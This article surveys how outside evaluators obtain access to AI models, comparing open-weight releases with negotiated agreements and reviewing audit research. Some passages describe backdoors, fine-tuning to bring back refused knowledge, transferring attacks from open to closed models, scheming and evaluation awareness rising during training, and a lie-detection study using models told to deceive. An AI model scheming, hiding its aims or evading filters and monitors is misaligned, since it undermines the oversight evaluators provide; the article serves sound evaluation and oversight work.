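# How Outside Evaluators Get Access to AI Models: Open Weights and Negotiated Agreements

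## What an outside evaluator needs and the two ways to get it

In a third-party evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test the model or check the company's safety claims. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their own models before releasing them, but they profit from the release, so governments, customers and the public have reason to want an independent evaluation. Its value depends partly on the evaluator's skill and partly on their access to the model, which can range from a chat window to a full copy.

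Some outside evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR, which specialises in testing the most capable models. University researchers build benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and look for ways around safeguards. Civil society groups test products on behalf of the people who use them, and some firms sell testing as a service. Governments have also set up their own institutes. The European Union and nine countries, including Kenya and the United States, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024.

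Outside evaluators also differ in the questions they ask. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the NAAIMES network, separates several kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as answering graduate-level science questions. A propensity evaluation estimates how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. Safeguard testing, or red-teaming, looks for weaknesses in the model's protections, and a human uplift study compares how well people carry out a task with and without the model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a more modest role for outsiders, who may confirm a developer's findings and supplement its expertise.

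One recent evaluation needed no special access. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a version of its chatbot with extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, had already run a full set of tests on ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch, it ran the same prompts again on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 prompts in all, and published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* on October 7. According to the institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, testers play a range of teenagers and often repeat a prompt because the answers vary. They ask the company for information but finish the assessment whether or not it replies. The company sees the findings before publication but cannot edit them. Part of the institute's money comes from industry, including makers of products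 it tests. Earlier in the year, the institute also ran more than 2,600 searches on Google's AI search features from accounts for users aged 11 and 15 (Common Sense Media, 2026).

OpenAI disputed the ChatGPT findings, and *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports one objection that outsiders can check and another that they can't. The testers had received no parental alerts on newly linked accounts. OpenAI replied that much of this testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Anyone with an account can check this by waiting a day and trying again. The testers had also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four cases that called for a crisis referral. OpenAI responded that its own larger-scale data showed a rise in the hotline resources that under-18 users saw. These statements could both be true, but an outsider with ordinary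 accounts can't examine the company's data to find out.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. The paper draws on an existing standard, AEF-1, which sets four minimum conditions. Evaluators need enough technical access, enough computing power to test repeatedly, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of their work. Enough technical access means at least being able to put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally being able to see its internals. The paper adds that evaluators also need to be able to continue their work after one project ends.

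An institute can take part in a test without meeting these conditions. In 2025, the government institutes jointly tested AI agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks). Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the published records, the lead institute ran them. Adan and colleagues concede that it is impossible to tell from such records whether Kenya chose that division of labour.

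### Weights, boxes and filters

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights, which training sets gradually. To answer a prompt, a computer combines the prompt's text with the weights in a large calculation. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect it and alter it, for instance by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint may be testing a slightly different model from the one customers later receive.

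Evaluators describe depth of access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, they see only the model's inputs and outputs, as any user does. Grey-box access reveals some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access reveals all of them, so the evaluator can follow the calculation through the model and change the weights to see what happens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers material around the model such as training data, source code, documentation and logs. The extra category is useful because an evaluator can have complete white-box access without any of this material.

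A product also contains more than its model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and anyone who downloads the weights gets the effects of that training, though fine-tuning can undo them. Developers also run system-level safeguards around the model: filters that check prompts and answers, and monitors that watch for misuse. These stay on the developer's machines. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (small programs that sort text into categories) and interface features, rather than a separate model. Even if OpenAI published the weights of the underlying model, nobody could test ChatGPT for Teens by downloading them. An evaluator with an ordinary account, on the other hand, may not be able to tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or a filter stopped it.

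### Two routes and a baseline

The baseline is public access, for which an evaluator needs only an account, some money and a willingness to accept the terms of service that bind every customer. The evaluator uses the model through the product or through the programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests. This is enough for the child-safety tests above and meets AEF-1's minimum requirement for technical access, but it can be awkward to test with. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists problems that outside testers run into, including very low limits on the number of requests, model updates in the middle of a test that invalidate earlier results, and providers that switch to a weaker version without notice when demand is high.

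Negotiated access is anything beyond this that a developer grants to a chosen outside party on agreed terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes it from a developer's perspective. OpenAI wrote that outside assessors by default get models that are public or ready for release. When a question requires more, OpenAI has supplied early checkpoints, models with fewer safeguards, and direct access to the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Some of these configurations are never released to the public. OpenAI (2026) explained that certain cybersecurity tests deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure what the model could do without them. In return, the assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI offers to pay them regardless of what they find, and some decline.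 At other developers, a few evaluators go further and work inside the company, with access to some of its internal systems, staff and documents.

The other route is open-weight release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Evaluators don't have to apply for access or get the company's approval for their findings.

Most open-weight models are not open source, though people often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and training code, and some attach licence conditions that open-source software would not carry. It gives the example of Meta's Llama models, which are released with weights and the code for running them, but without the training code and under a restrictive licence. The missing parts matter when an evaluator is investigating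 causes. A researcher with the weights can establish that a model has some dangerous piece of knowledge, but tracing where it came from is much harder without the training data.

Bengio and colleagues place the options on a seven-step scale: models that no outsider can use, chat products, API access, fine-tuning through an API, downloadable weights, and two top steps that add data and code, with and without restrictions on use. The scale describes what a developer offers to its users at large, so it has no step for negotiated access. A company can give one evaluator extensive access to a model and keep it closed to everyone else. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, deal with this by splitting access into three parts: which aspect of the model (weights, data, outputs), in which style (querying, inspecting, fine-tuning, modifying),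 and for which group of people. In their terms, an open-weight release fixes the aspect and opens it to every group, while a negotiated agreement can set all three parts.

A model can pass from one route to another. A developer may sell access through a public interface and later publish the weights, which lets testers who had only used the interface examine the model's internals. Some developers plan the sequence as a staged release, giving access to progressively larger groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, published as open weights in August 2025, first went through a form of negotiated access. OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned them for harm to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them, and over several weeks it took recommendations from outside assessors on its methods and results. The assessors did not repeat the experiments because, according to OpenAI, few organisations outside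 the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to do so.

### Released is not the same as accessible

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest general statement of that last point. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. The paper argues that debates about openness focus on whether a developer has made a component available and overlook whether people can use it. It groups the obstacles to use under three headings.

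Resourcing covers hardware and money. The paper compares four leading models of early 2025, two with open weights (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3) and two without (OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet). All four are now old, but the calculation still shows how the problem arises. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes in their original format of two bytes each. The Nvidia H100, the processor used in the comparison, holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 11 processors. The working memory for the longest prompts the model accepts, about 123 gigabytes, raises that to 12. At roughly $25,000 each, they cost $300,000, not including servers, electricity and maintenance. Storing each weight in one byte cuts this to eight processors and $200,000, but may reduce the model's performance.

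An evaluator can spend less by renting processors from a cloud company instead of buying them, or by paying an inference provider, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them. One such provider charged about $5 for every million tokens (word fragments) sent to the same Llama model and $16 for every million it produced. But an evaluator who uses an inference provider usually sees only inputs and outputs, so a small charity can be limited to black-box access even when a well-funded laboratory has white-box access to the same published weights.

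Solaiman and colleagues use the category "technical usability" for the software and skill that stand between a person and a component: interfaces, fine-tuning tools, licences, and restrictions by age or country. A good chat interface lets a child psychologist test a model without writing code. But filters can distort the user's impression of how the model performs, and the company can replace the model behind the interface without telling anyone. A copy on the evaluator's own machine stays the same, but running it correctly takes skill. NAAIMES warns that a model can run in a degraded state because of compression or faulty settings, particularly when evaluators host it themselves, and advises them to compare early results with the developer's published scores.

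The remaining heading, utility, covers whether a model suits the evaluator's purpose once they have access to it. This depends on which languages it supports, how much text it can handle, whether it accepts images, and how complete its documentation is. Whether a model's weights are open doesn't determine its utility. For example, the documentation for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, lists eight languages but not Swahili, which is on the list for GPT-4, a closed model.

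The framework is limited as a guide to auditing. Solaiman and colleagues wrote it to weigh the benefits and risks of releases in general, so they present every variable that helps an honest tester as also helping a malicious user. They also do not measure how much any one obstacle reduces the quality of an evaluation. Still, the framework applies to both open weights and negotiated agreements. For example, a developer may agree to give white-box access to a group that has no engineers to use it, in which case the model is released to the group but not accessible to it.

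### Measuring speed

Deep access that arrives late may be worth less than shallow access that arrives early, so it helps to have fixed measures of time.

Time to access is the delay between a model's completion, or its announcement, and an evaluator's first test of it. For an open-weight model, the delay from announcement can be zero, since anyone with the equipment can download it that day, but the finished model may have existed inside the company for months. An evaluator who receives an early checkpoint under a negotiated agreement starts testing before the announcement, so the delay measured from that date is negative.

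The access window is the period during which the evaluator may use the model. An evaluator who downloads the weights can use them indefinitely, while a negotiated agreement sets how long access lasts. More ambitious methods need longer windows. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts the requirement for the more experimental white-box work at over 20 business days. Evaluators can also lose access for lack of money. Adan and colleagues found that African evaluation projects often relied on free credits from API or cloud providers, which expire.

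Time to publication is the time from the first test to the published findings. For ChatGPT for Teens, it was at most 50 days, the time between the launch and the report. A negotiated agreement adds time for the developer's review, and the contract may also make publication depend on the model's release. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has made public, confidential information includes the outputs of any model not yet available to the general public, including "versions and snapshots". Read literally, that would keep findings about a checkpoint that was never released confidential even after the finished model was released, unless OpenAI agreed to publication.

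Finally, it matters whether results arrive before or after release. Early results can lead a developer to delay a launch or change the safeguards that go with it. Later results can still warn users, and the developer of a hosted product can respond by changing it for everyone at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded. The public can examine such a model in depth only after its weights are published, when that decision can no longer be reversed.

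## Conceptual analyses: what each route can supply

By 2023, developers offered most of their strongest models only through products and APIs, partly for commercial reasons and partly for fear of misuse. Safety researchers outside the companies often couldn't get the access their work required. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, investigated what these researchers needed. As a remedy, they discussed structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own machines but gives approved researchers an interface that can do more than the public one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) also considered gated downloads, in which a developer sends the weights only to researchers who need them. Under either arrangement, someone has to choose the researchers, a difficulty the 2023 paper on open-sourcing acknowledged.

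### The argument against black-box audits

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access. Governments were starting to rely on audits, as New York City did in its law on automated hiring tools, but every publicly known outside audit of a leading proprietary model had been black-box. Casper and colleagues argue that this could do harm, because a weak audit can lead regulators and the public to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

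Their main objection to black-box testing is that nobody can try every input. The evaluator has to guess which prompts are worth sending, and finding no failures may only mean that the guesses were poor. Ordinary test sets tend to miss backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), for example. A developer that knows the test prompts can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The evaluator can't test the model separately from its filters. Asking the model to explain its answers is little help, since the explanations often don't match how it reached them. When the evaluator finds a failure, black-box access gives few clues about the cause, so the usual repair is to train the model on the failing examples and hope that this fixes the rest.

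White-box access lets evaluators look for failures with less guesswork. With the weights, they can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can also alter the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes, to find failures that are hard to trigger with a prompt. Fine-tuning reveals dormant abilities. If training on a few harmful examples brings back knowledge that the model normally refuses to share, safety training had hidden that knowledge without removing it.

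Open-weight models already help with testing closed ones. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers created several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by developing them on open models with white-box methods and then transferring them.

The paper also claims that white-box methods can provide evidence that a problem is absent, which black-box tests struggle to do. Its example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot answers conservatives and liberals differently. Black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it did not. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. If it succeeds, that doesn't show that the model panders, because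 a capable model will usually register what a user has said about their politics. Casper and colleagues describe these interpretability methods as imperfect and still under development.

Auditors also benefit from outside-the-box access, which includes training data, the developer's own test results, and records of its decisions. The test results show where further tests would be most useful, and the records are evidence of whether the company acted responsibly. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds incident reports, meeting notes, accounts of how much computing power the company used, and interviews with staff.

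*Black-Box Access is Insufficient* concludes that auditors should always state what access they had, and that they should get more access when an audit is meant to provide more scrutiny. The paper is persuasive on what deeper access makes possible, but it surveys techniques and does not measure how many more problems an auditor would find in practice. Three of its authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that stood to benefit from better access.

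*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on the strengths of black-box testing. It treats black-box access as the minimum needed for an informative audit, because such access provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The same tests work on any model, whatever its design, and they expose fewer of the developer's secrets. The paper also maintains that black-box results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice, a claim that has become harder to accept as models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Still, the two papers are compatible on the main point, that an auditor needs to query the system and that whether this is enough depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later found that it does depend on the question by comparing different audit tasks in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*.

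### Three dimensions and three access levels

Kembery and colleagues warned in 2024 that the phrase "spectrum of access" can mislead, because it suggests that each step up makes a model more useful for every purpose. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which Jacob Charnock, Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in January 2026, avoids some of this problem by separating three dimensions. Model access covers what evaluators can do with the model. Model information covers what the developer tells them about its training data, deployment settings, internal tests and safeguards. The time frame is how long they have. The paper then combines these dimensions into three access levels, intended to match the grades of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

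Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access with limited information. Evaluators can query the model before release, read its raw chain of thought, and test earlier checkpoints. They also get a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can switch the filters on and off. The developer describes its safeguards and, in broad terms, the training data. It also discloses the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, and attests to its internal test results without sharing them. Evaluators have at least 20 business days. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and for new models that pose low systemic risk, and describes it as likely to reveal only obvious vulnerabilities.

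AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can see the probabilities the model assigns to each word, change how it picks words, see how the filters respond, and fine-tune the model on their own data. The developer also explains in detail how it ran its internal tests and configured the model's tools. This level might suit a release with a significant jump in capabilities and, according to the paper, is clearly within reach of the leading companies.

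AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. Evaluators can work with activations and gradients, inspect the filters directly, and fine-tune with their own loss function, the formula whose value training minimises. They receive a detailed breakdown of the training data, full reports and transcripts from internal tests, and the thresholds at which the filters act. They have more than 20 business days. The paper reserves AL3 for step-changes in capabilities, deployment decisions that depend on the results, and cases where tools such as secure enclaves can protect the model.

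The levels are useful shorthand, but the boundaries between them are unclear. The paper describes AL1 as giving minimal information, yet AL1 includes fairly detailed data on safeguards. It also describes AL2 as giving longer windows, although both levels provide 20 days. The authors sorted the items using published practice, earlier literature and discussions with experts, rather than by measuring what evaluators find at each level. Much of the evidence for AL3 comes from open-weight models, and when the paper appeared, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model.

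*Expanding External Access* also considers whether a developer can make up for limited access in one dimension by giving more in another. Sometimes this partly works. For example, word probabilities give steadier results from fewer samples, which helps an evaluator who is short of time. But a backdoor may remain very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the full training data, and a large file of documents is of little use to an evaluator who has three days to read it.

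### The two routes item by item

The taxonomy makes it possible to compare an open-weight release with two forms of negotiated access: a typical black-box test before release, and the embedded evaluator proposed in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Under that proposal, evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models have the aims their developers intended. In the table, "level" means the lowest access level that calls for the item.

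| Item | Level | Open-weight release | Typical negotiated black-box test | Embedded evaluator, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | | | | |
| Prompts and answers | AL1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raw chain of thought | AL1 | Yes, if the model writes one | Sometimes | Yes |
| Earlier checkpoints | AL1 | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Helpful-only version | AL1 | Evaluator can approximate it by fine-tuning | Sometimes | If in scope |
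| Switching the developer's filters on and off | AL1 | No, filters stay with the developer | Sometimes | If in scope |
| Word probabilities | AL2 | Yes | Rarely | If in scope |
| Fine-tuning on own data | AL2 | Yes | Rarely | If in scope |
| Activations, gradients, own loss function | AL3 | Yes | No | If in scope |
| Direct inspection of filters | AL3 | No | No | Yes |
| **Model information** | | | | |
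| System prompt of the developer's product | AL1 | Only if published | Sometimes | Yes |
| Internal test results | AL1 (assurances), AL3 (full reports) | Only if published | Assurances at most | Full records |
| Detailed training data | AL3 | No | No | Samples, if in scope |
| **Time** | | | | |
| Before release | 20 business days or more | None | Often days | Continuous |
| After release | Not specified | Unlimited | Public access only | While the arrangement lasts |

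An open-weight release provides nearly all the model access in AL3 but does not meet AL1. Evaluators get the weights too late to test the model before release, and they don't get the checkpoints, the filters or most of the information. The release falls short of AL1 partly because the levels describe what a developer should give evaluators before deployment, so unlimited time for testing afterwards doesn't count. The gap still matters to anyone who wants to influence the release decision.

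The negotiated black-box test often falls short of AL1 too, for other reasons. Its evaluators may be the only outsiders to see the model before launch, but they have little time and must trust much of what the developer tells them. As proposed, the embedded evaluator comes closest to AL3, but the early cases were narrower. For example, when METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they could not query the model involved.

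The routes therefore shouldn't be ranked from shallow to deep. Open weights are clearly better for some questions, such as how dangerous a model could become in the hands of someone determined to misuse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary prompting gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. To get a tighter upper estimate, evaluators have to tamper with the model as an attacker would, by fine-tuning it or editing its weights. Anyone with a downloaded copy and enough equipment can do this, using the same public tools as the attacker. Other teams can then repeat the work on an identical model, which is rarely possible after a private test.

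A downloaded copy of a model may be useless for answering questions about how the model developed. According to Charnock and colleagues, scheming (pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to follow instructions) can increase during training and later stop being visible. An evaluator who tests only the finished model could miss it, however thoroughly they examine the weights. The paper cites a related measurement from OpenAI's o3, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. An evaluator needs checkpoints to see a trend like this, and probably also needs the training tasks from the same period to explain it.

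Some questions can't be answered by studying any version of the model, whether through black-box tests or its weights. For example, a company may use AI agents to write its code and run its experiments, with monitors to catch misbehaviour. Whether those monitors cover all the agents, and whether anybody reads the alerts, depends on the company's systems and staff.

### Do published weights amount to full access?

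An open-weight release gives outsiders white-box access to the model itself, so a well-equipped evaluator can run any calculation on the finished model that the developer can.

Fine-tuning requires suitable code and settings, which Casper and colleagues say a developer may spend weeks or months refining. Permission to fine-tune is therefore more useful when the developer also shares its own. Without them, an evaluator might try to bring out a dangerous ability, fail, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't have it.

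The lack of training data is a particular problem for open-weight models because, without filters or durable safety training, much of their safety depends on what they learned in the first place. Tse and colleagues describe removing hazardous material from training data as one of the most durable defences currently available. Evaluators with the weights can test this defence by trying to draw out or restore the missing knowledge. To judge it directly, they would also need to see what the developer removed and what slipped through, but an open-weight release usually leaves out the necessary documents and data.

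A developer can close some of this gap by publishing more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes additional benefits when developers share evaluation tools, training data, code and documentation along with the weights. Even then, outsiders could not evaluate the model before release or see how the company makes decisions.

A staged release can provide some of that time. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, released GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A few outsiders therefore had time with the model before the weights were released, and everyone else got white-box access afterwards. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is the company's own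 account, and it does not show how much influence the partners had.

### Developers' objections and the proposed replies

Developers' most serious objection is that deeper access makes it more likely that the weights or other sensitive information will be stolen or leaked. *Expanding External Access* describes how an evaluator with access to word probabilities could work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator who has tested the filters knows how to get around them, and one with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. People who test models for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another, and embedded evaluators may overhear things unrelated to their work.

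The proposed safeguards are technical, physical and legal. Casper and colleagues suggest "de facto white-box access," in which auditors can run any process on the model through an interface but can't copy its weights. In a variation, the developer gives auditors a mock model to write their tests on, then runs the tests on the real one. Auditors can also work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors. Contracts can add confidentiality rules and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor, similar to the one-year restriction on some senior bank examiners in the United States.

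Charnock and colleagues argue that bringing evaluators on site can be safer than giving them remote access, because the developer doesn't have to expose login details over the internet. It's plausible that this protects the model better, but evaluators on site will see more of the company's other secrets. Casper and colleagues admit that designing an interface for auditors that is flexible, comprehensive and secure is an open research problem, since some combinations of outputs could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

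The objection that white-box access risks theft is much weaker when a developer has published the weights, because anyone can already download them. The developer can still object to sharing its training data, code and filters, which outside evaluators of open-weight models lack.

Developers also worry about what evaluators might find. A critical report could damage a company's reputation, and a court could demand the evaluator's records, as happened when an American judge ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk. Charnock and colleagues respond that developers will largely have to accept it, since assessments are meant to find problems. They suggest letting the company check facts, redact sensitive details and publish a response. They also mention exit clauses that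 would let a developer withdraw before publication. That seems too generous, because a company could use such a clause to bury the findings the public most needs.

The more mundane objection is staff time. The developer's staff have to vet the evaluators, set up their accounts, supervise them and answer their questions, often in the busy weeks before a launch. Standard contracts and a single contact person would help. Charnock and colleagues expect the relative burden to be heavier for the evaluators, because few organisations are qualified to do embedded work and each assessment takes staff away from other tests. An open-weight release avoids nearly all of this negotiation, but the evaluator then works without the developer's help.

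### The model access gap

All of these comparisons assume that the model in question will be released. If a company keeps its strongest models for its own use, outsiders may be examining the wrong ones. Nardo (2026), in *Model access for third-parties*, calls the difference between what employees and outside safety groups can use a "model access gap", and argues for "parity", meaning a small gap. The essay, published in July, lists five causes in order of expected severity:

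- The company never releases its best model, or gives it only to selected partners.
- It releases the model, but months after its own staff began using it.
- Outsiders get the model with safeguards that don't apply to staff.
- High prices or usage limits prevent outsiders from using it as heavily.
- Staff can fine-tune the model for their tasks, and outsiders can't.

Nardo guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones. The lag matters more if progress accelerates. In one forecast Nardo uses, the best AI of February 2029 speeds up software research 84-fold, while a model three months older speeds it up ninefold. These figures are speculative, and Nardo expects them to overstate the gap, because outsiders would use AI for work that it speeds up less.

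The essay is mainly about using models to do safety work. One commenter made a point that matters for auditing, which is that researchers who want to study a model need fine-tuning and access to its internals, not just a fast assistant. Other commenters disputed the essay's view that safeguards would probably be a minor obstacle. One reported that safeguards against cyberattacks had become a huge problem for their research on controlling AI systems, and others said that filters had blocked harmless questions.

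The case for parity in auditing is simpler and doesn't depend on forecasts for 2029. A model can cause harm inside a company before any customer sees it, for instance by breaking out of a test environment. If outsiders test models only when a launch is approaching, they will test some too late and never see others. Publishing weights can't solve this, because a company may still be using a stronger model in private than the one it publishes. Charnock and colleagues therefore want embedded evaluators to work continuously and to receive whatever they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

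The concern has become more pressing since Nardo wrote. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, spoke to more than two dozen sources and reported on November 24 that staff at both companies believed their most powerful models might be too dangerous to release. If the companies act on those fears, the gap could last much longer than six months.

Proposals differ on who should get access. Nardo's list of outsiders includes METR, academic laboratories and grantmakers, though Nardo allows that three to five organisations might account for most of the benefit. Embedded access would also reach only a few people. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would give everyone access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company could use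 a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would amend this to require the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Any evaluator with an account could then test the model before it helped build a successor, but the public would also get the models that some of the companies' own employees consider unsafe.

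## Controlled experiments: how much deeper access improves an audit

Casper and colleagues supported their case for white-box audits with a survey of techniques. Measuring how much white-box access helps requires an experiment. The experimenters have to know in advance what is wrong with the model, or they can't tell what an auditor has missed. Usually they plant a fault, give auditors different kinds of access, and see who finds it.

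Goyal and colleagues published the most systematic attempt to measure how much deeper access improves an audit, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, on November 25, 2026. Their starting point is that companies resist giving auditors deeper access, and that the argument over access has drawn attention away from auditors' shortages of data (the number of queries they can put to the model) and compute. If extra queries could make up for a closed model, auditors could bargain for those instead.

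### Seven steps to an exchange rate

The auditor in these experiments is a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever information an auditor could get from the model and turns it into a finding. The method has seven steps:

1. Choose an audit task, such as measuring how differently a model treats two groups of people.
2. Choose a score for the auditor's performance.
3. Design a probe and train it on examples with known answers.
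4. Choose the resources to vary and the amounts of each.
5. Train and score the probe at every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Draw lines through the combinations that give the same score.

These lines are level curves, like the contour lines that join points of equal height on a map. If *r* is a combination of resources and *P(r)* is the best score for it, a level curve contains every *r* with the same *P(r)*. Moving along the curve gives the exchange rate between two resources, which is how much more of one an auditor needs to make up for having less of the other. Where the curve runs parallel to the compute axis, extra compute doesn't improve the audit, so it can't make up for having less of another resource.

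*P(r)* is a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. Measuring it requires a researcher who has every level of access and knows the right answers, which no working auditor does. Outsiders can trace these curves for an open-weight model, but they would need the developer's help for a closed one.

Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and compute in each of their experiments. Access ranged from the model's output, to the numerical score behind that output, to the hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output. They measured data as the number of queries or recorded exchanges, and compute as the number of adjustable values in the probe. This narrow definition of compute excludes the hardware needed to run the audited model. They ran each combination 64 times to see how much the results depended on chance.

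### Fairness and manipulation in small classifiers

The fairness task was to estimate a demographic parity gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small yes-or-no classifiers on synthetic data, adjusting the training to produce a wide range of gaps. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's responses and estimated the gap for classifiers outside its training set. Its score was the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimate and the true gap. An MAE of 0.03 means the estimates were off by three percentage points on average.

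Access to the internals cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and adding queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. With 100 queries and a large probe, predictions alone gave quite accurate estimates. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mostly needs enough of them. Someone checking a hiring tool for this kind of disparity would do better to negotiate for a higher query limit than for access to the model's internals.

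The manipulation task assumed a dishonest developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. A company might, for instance, hide a rejection by reporting the model's approval of a similar applicant. The probe had to detect such swaps in the responses of 1,500 other small classifiers. Its score was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.50.

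When the probe received only the predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A yes-or-no prediction alone contains no information about the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps information about the input that later layers have lost. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, but larger probes rarely helped.

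Access was decisive here, but it raised the average only to roughly 0.7. Although that average includes runs with very little data, it is still far from reliable detection. The benefit also depended on how carefully the simulated developer cheated. When Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute inputs more crudely, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection.

A real company could also try to fake the internals it sends to an auditor, though it would have to fake many layers consistently. Evaluators who download the weights avoid this risk because they run the model themselves, but they still have to take the company's word that its product uses the same model.

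The classifiers in both experiments each take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 weights, compared with tens of billions in a language model. They are useful for working out why access helps with one question and not another, but the gains may not be the same size in language models.

### Lie detection in language models

For the remaining task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a hidden instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. In one example, Llama said that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was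 a traditional Kyrgyz dish.

The probe received the question and the reply but not the hidden instruction. Depending on the access level, it also received a summary of the word probabilities and the activations from up to six hidden layers. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC over the four models.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
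| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same plus six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

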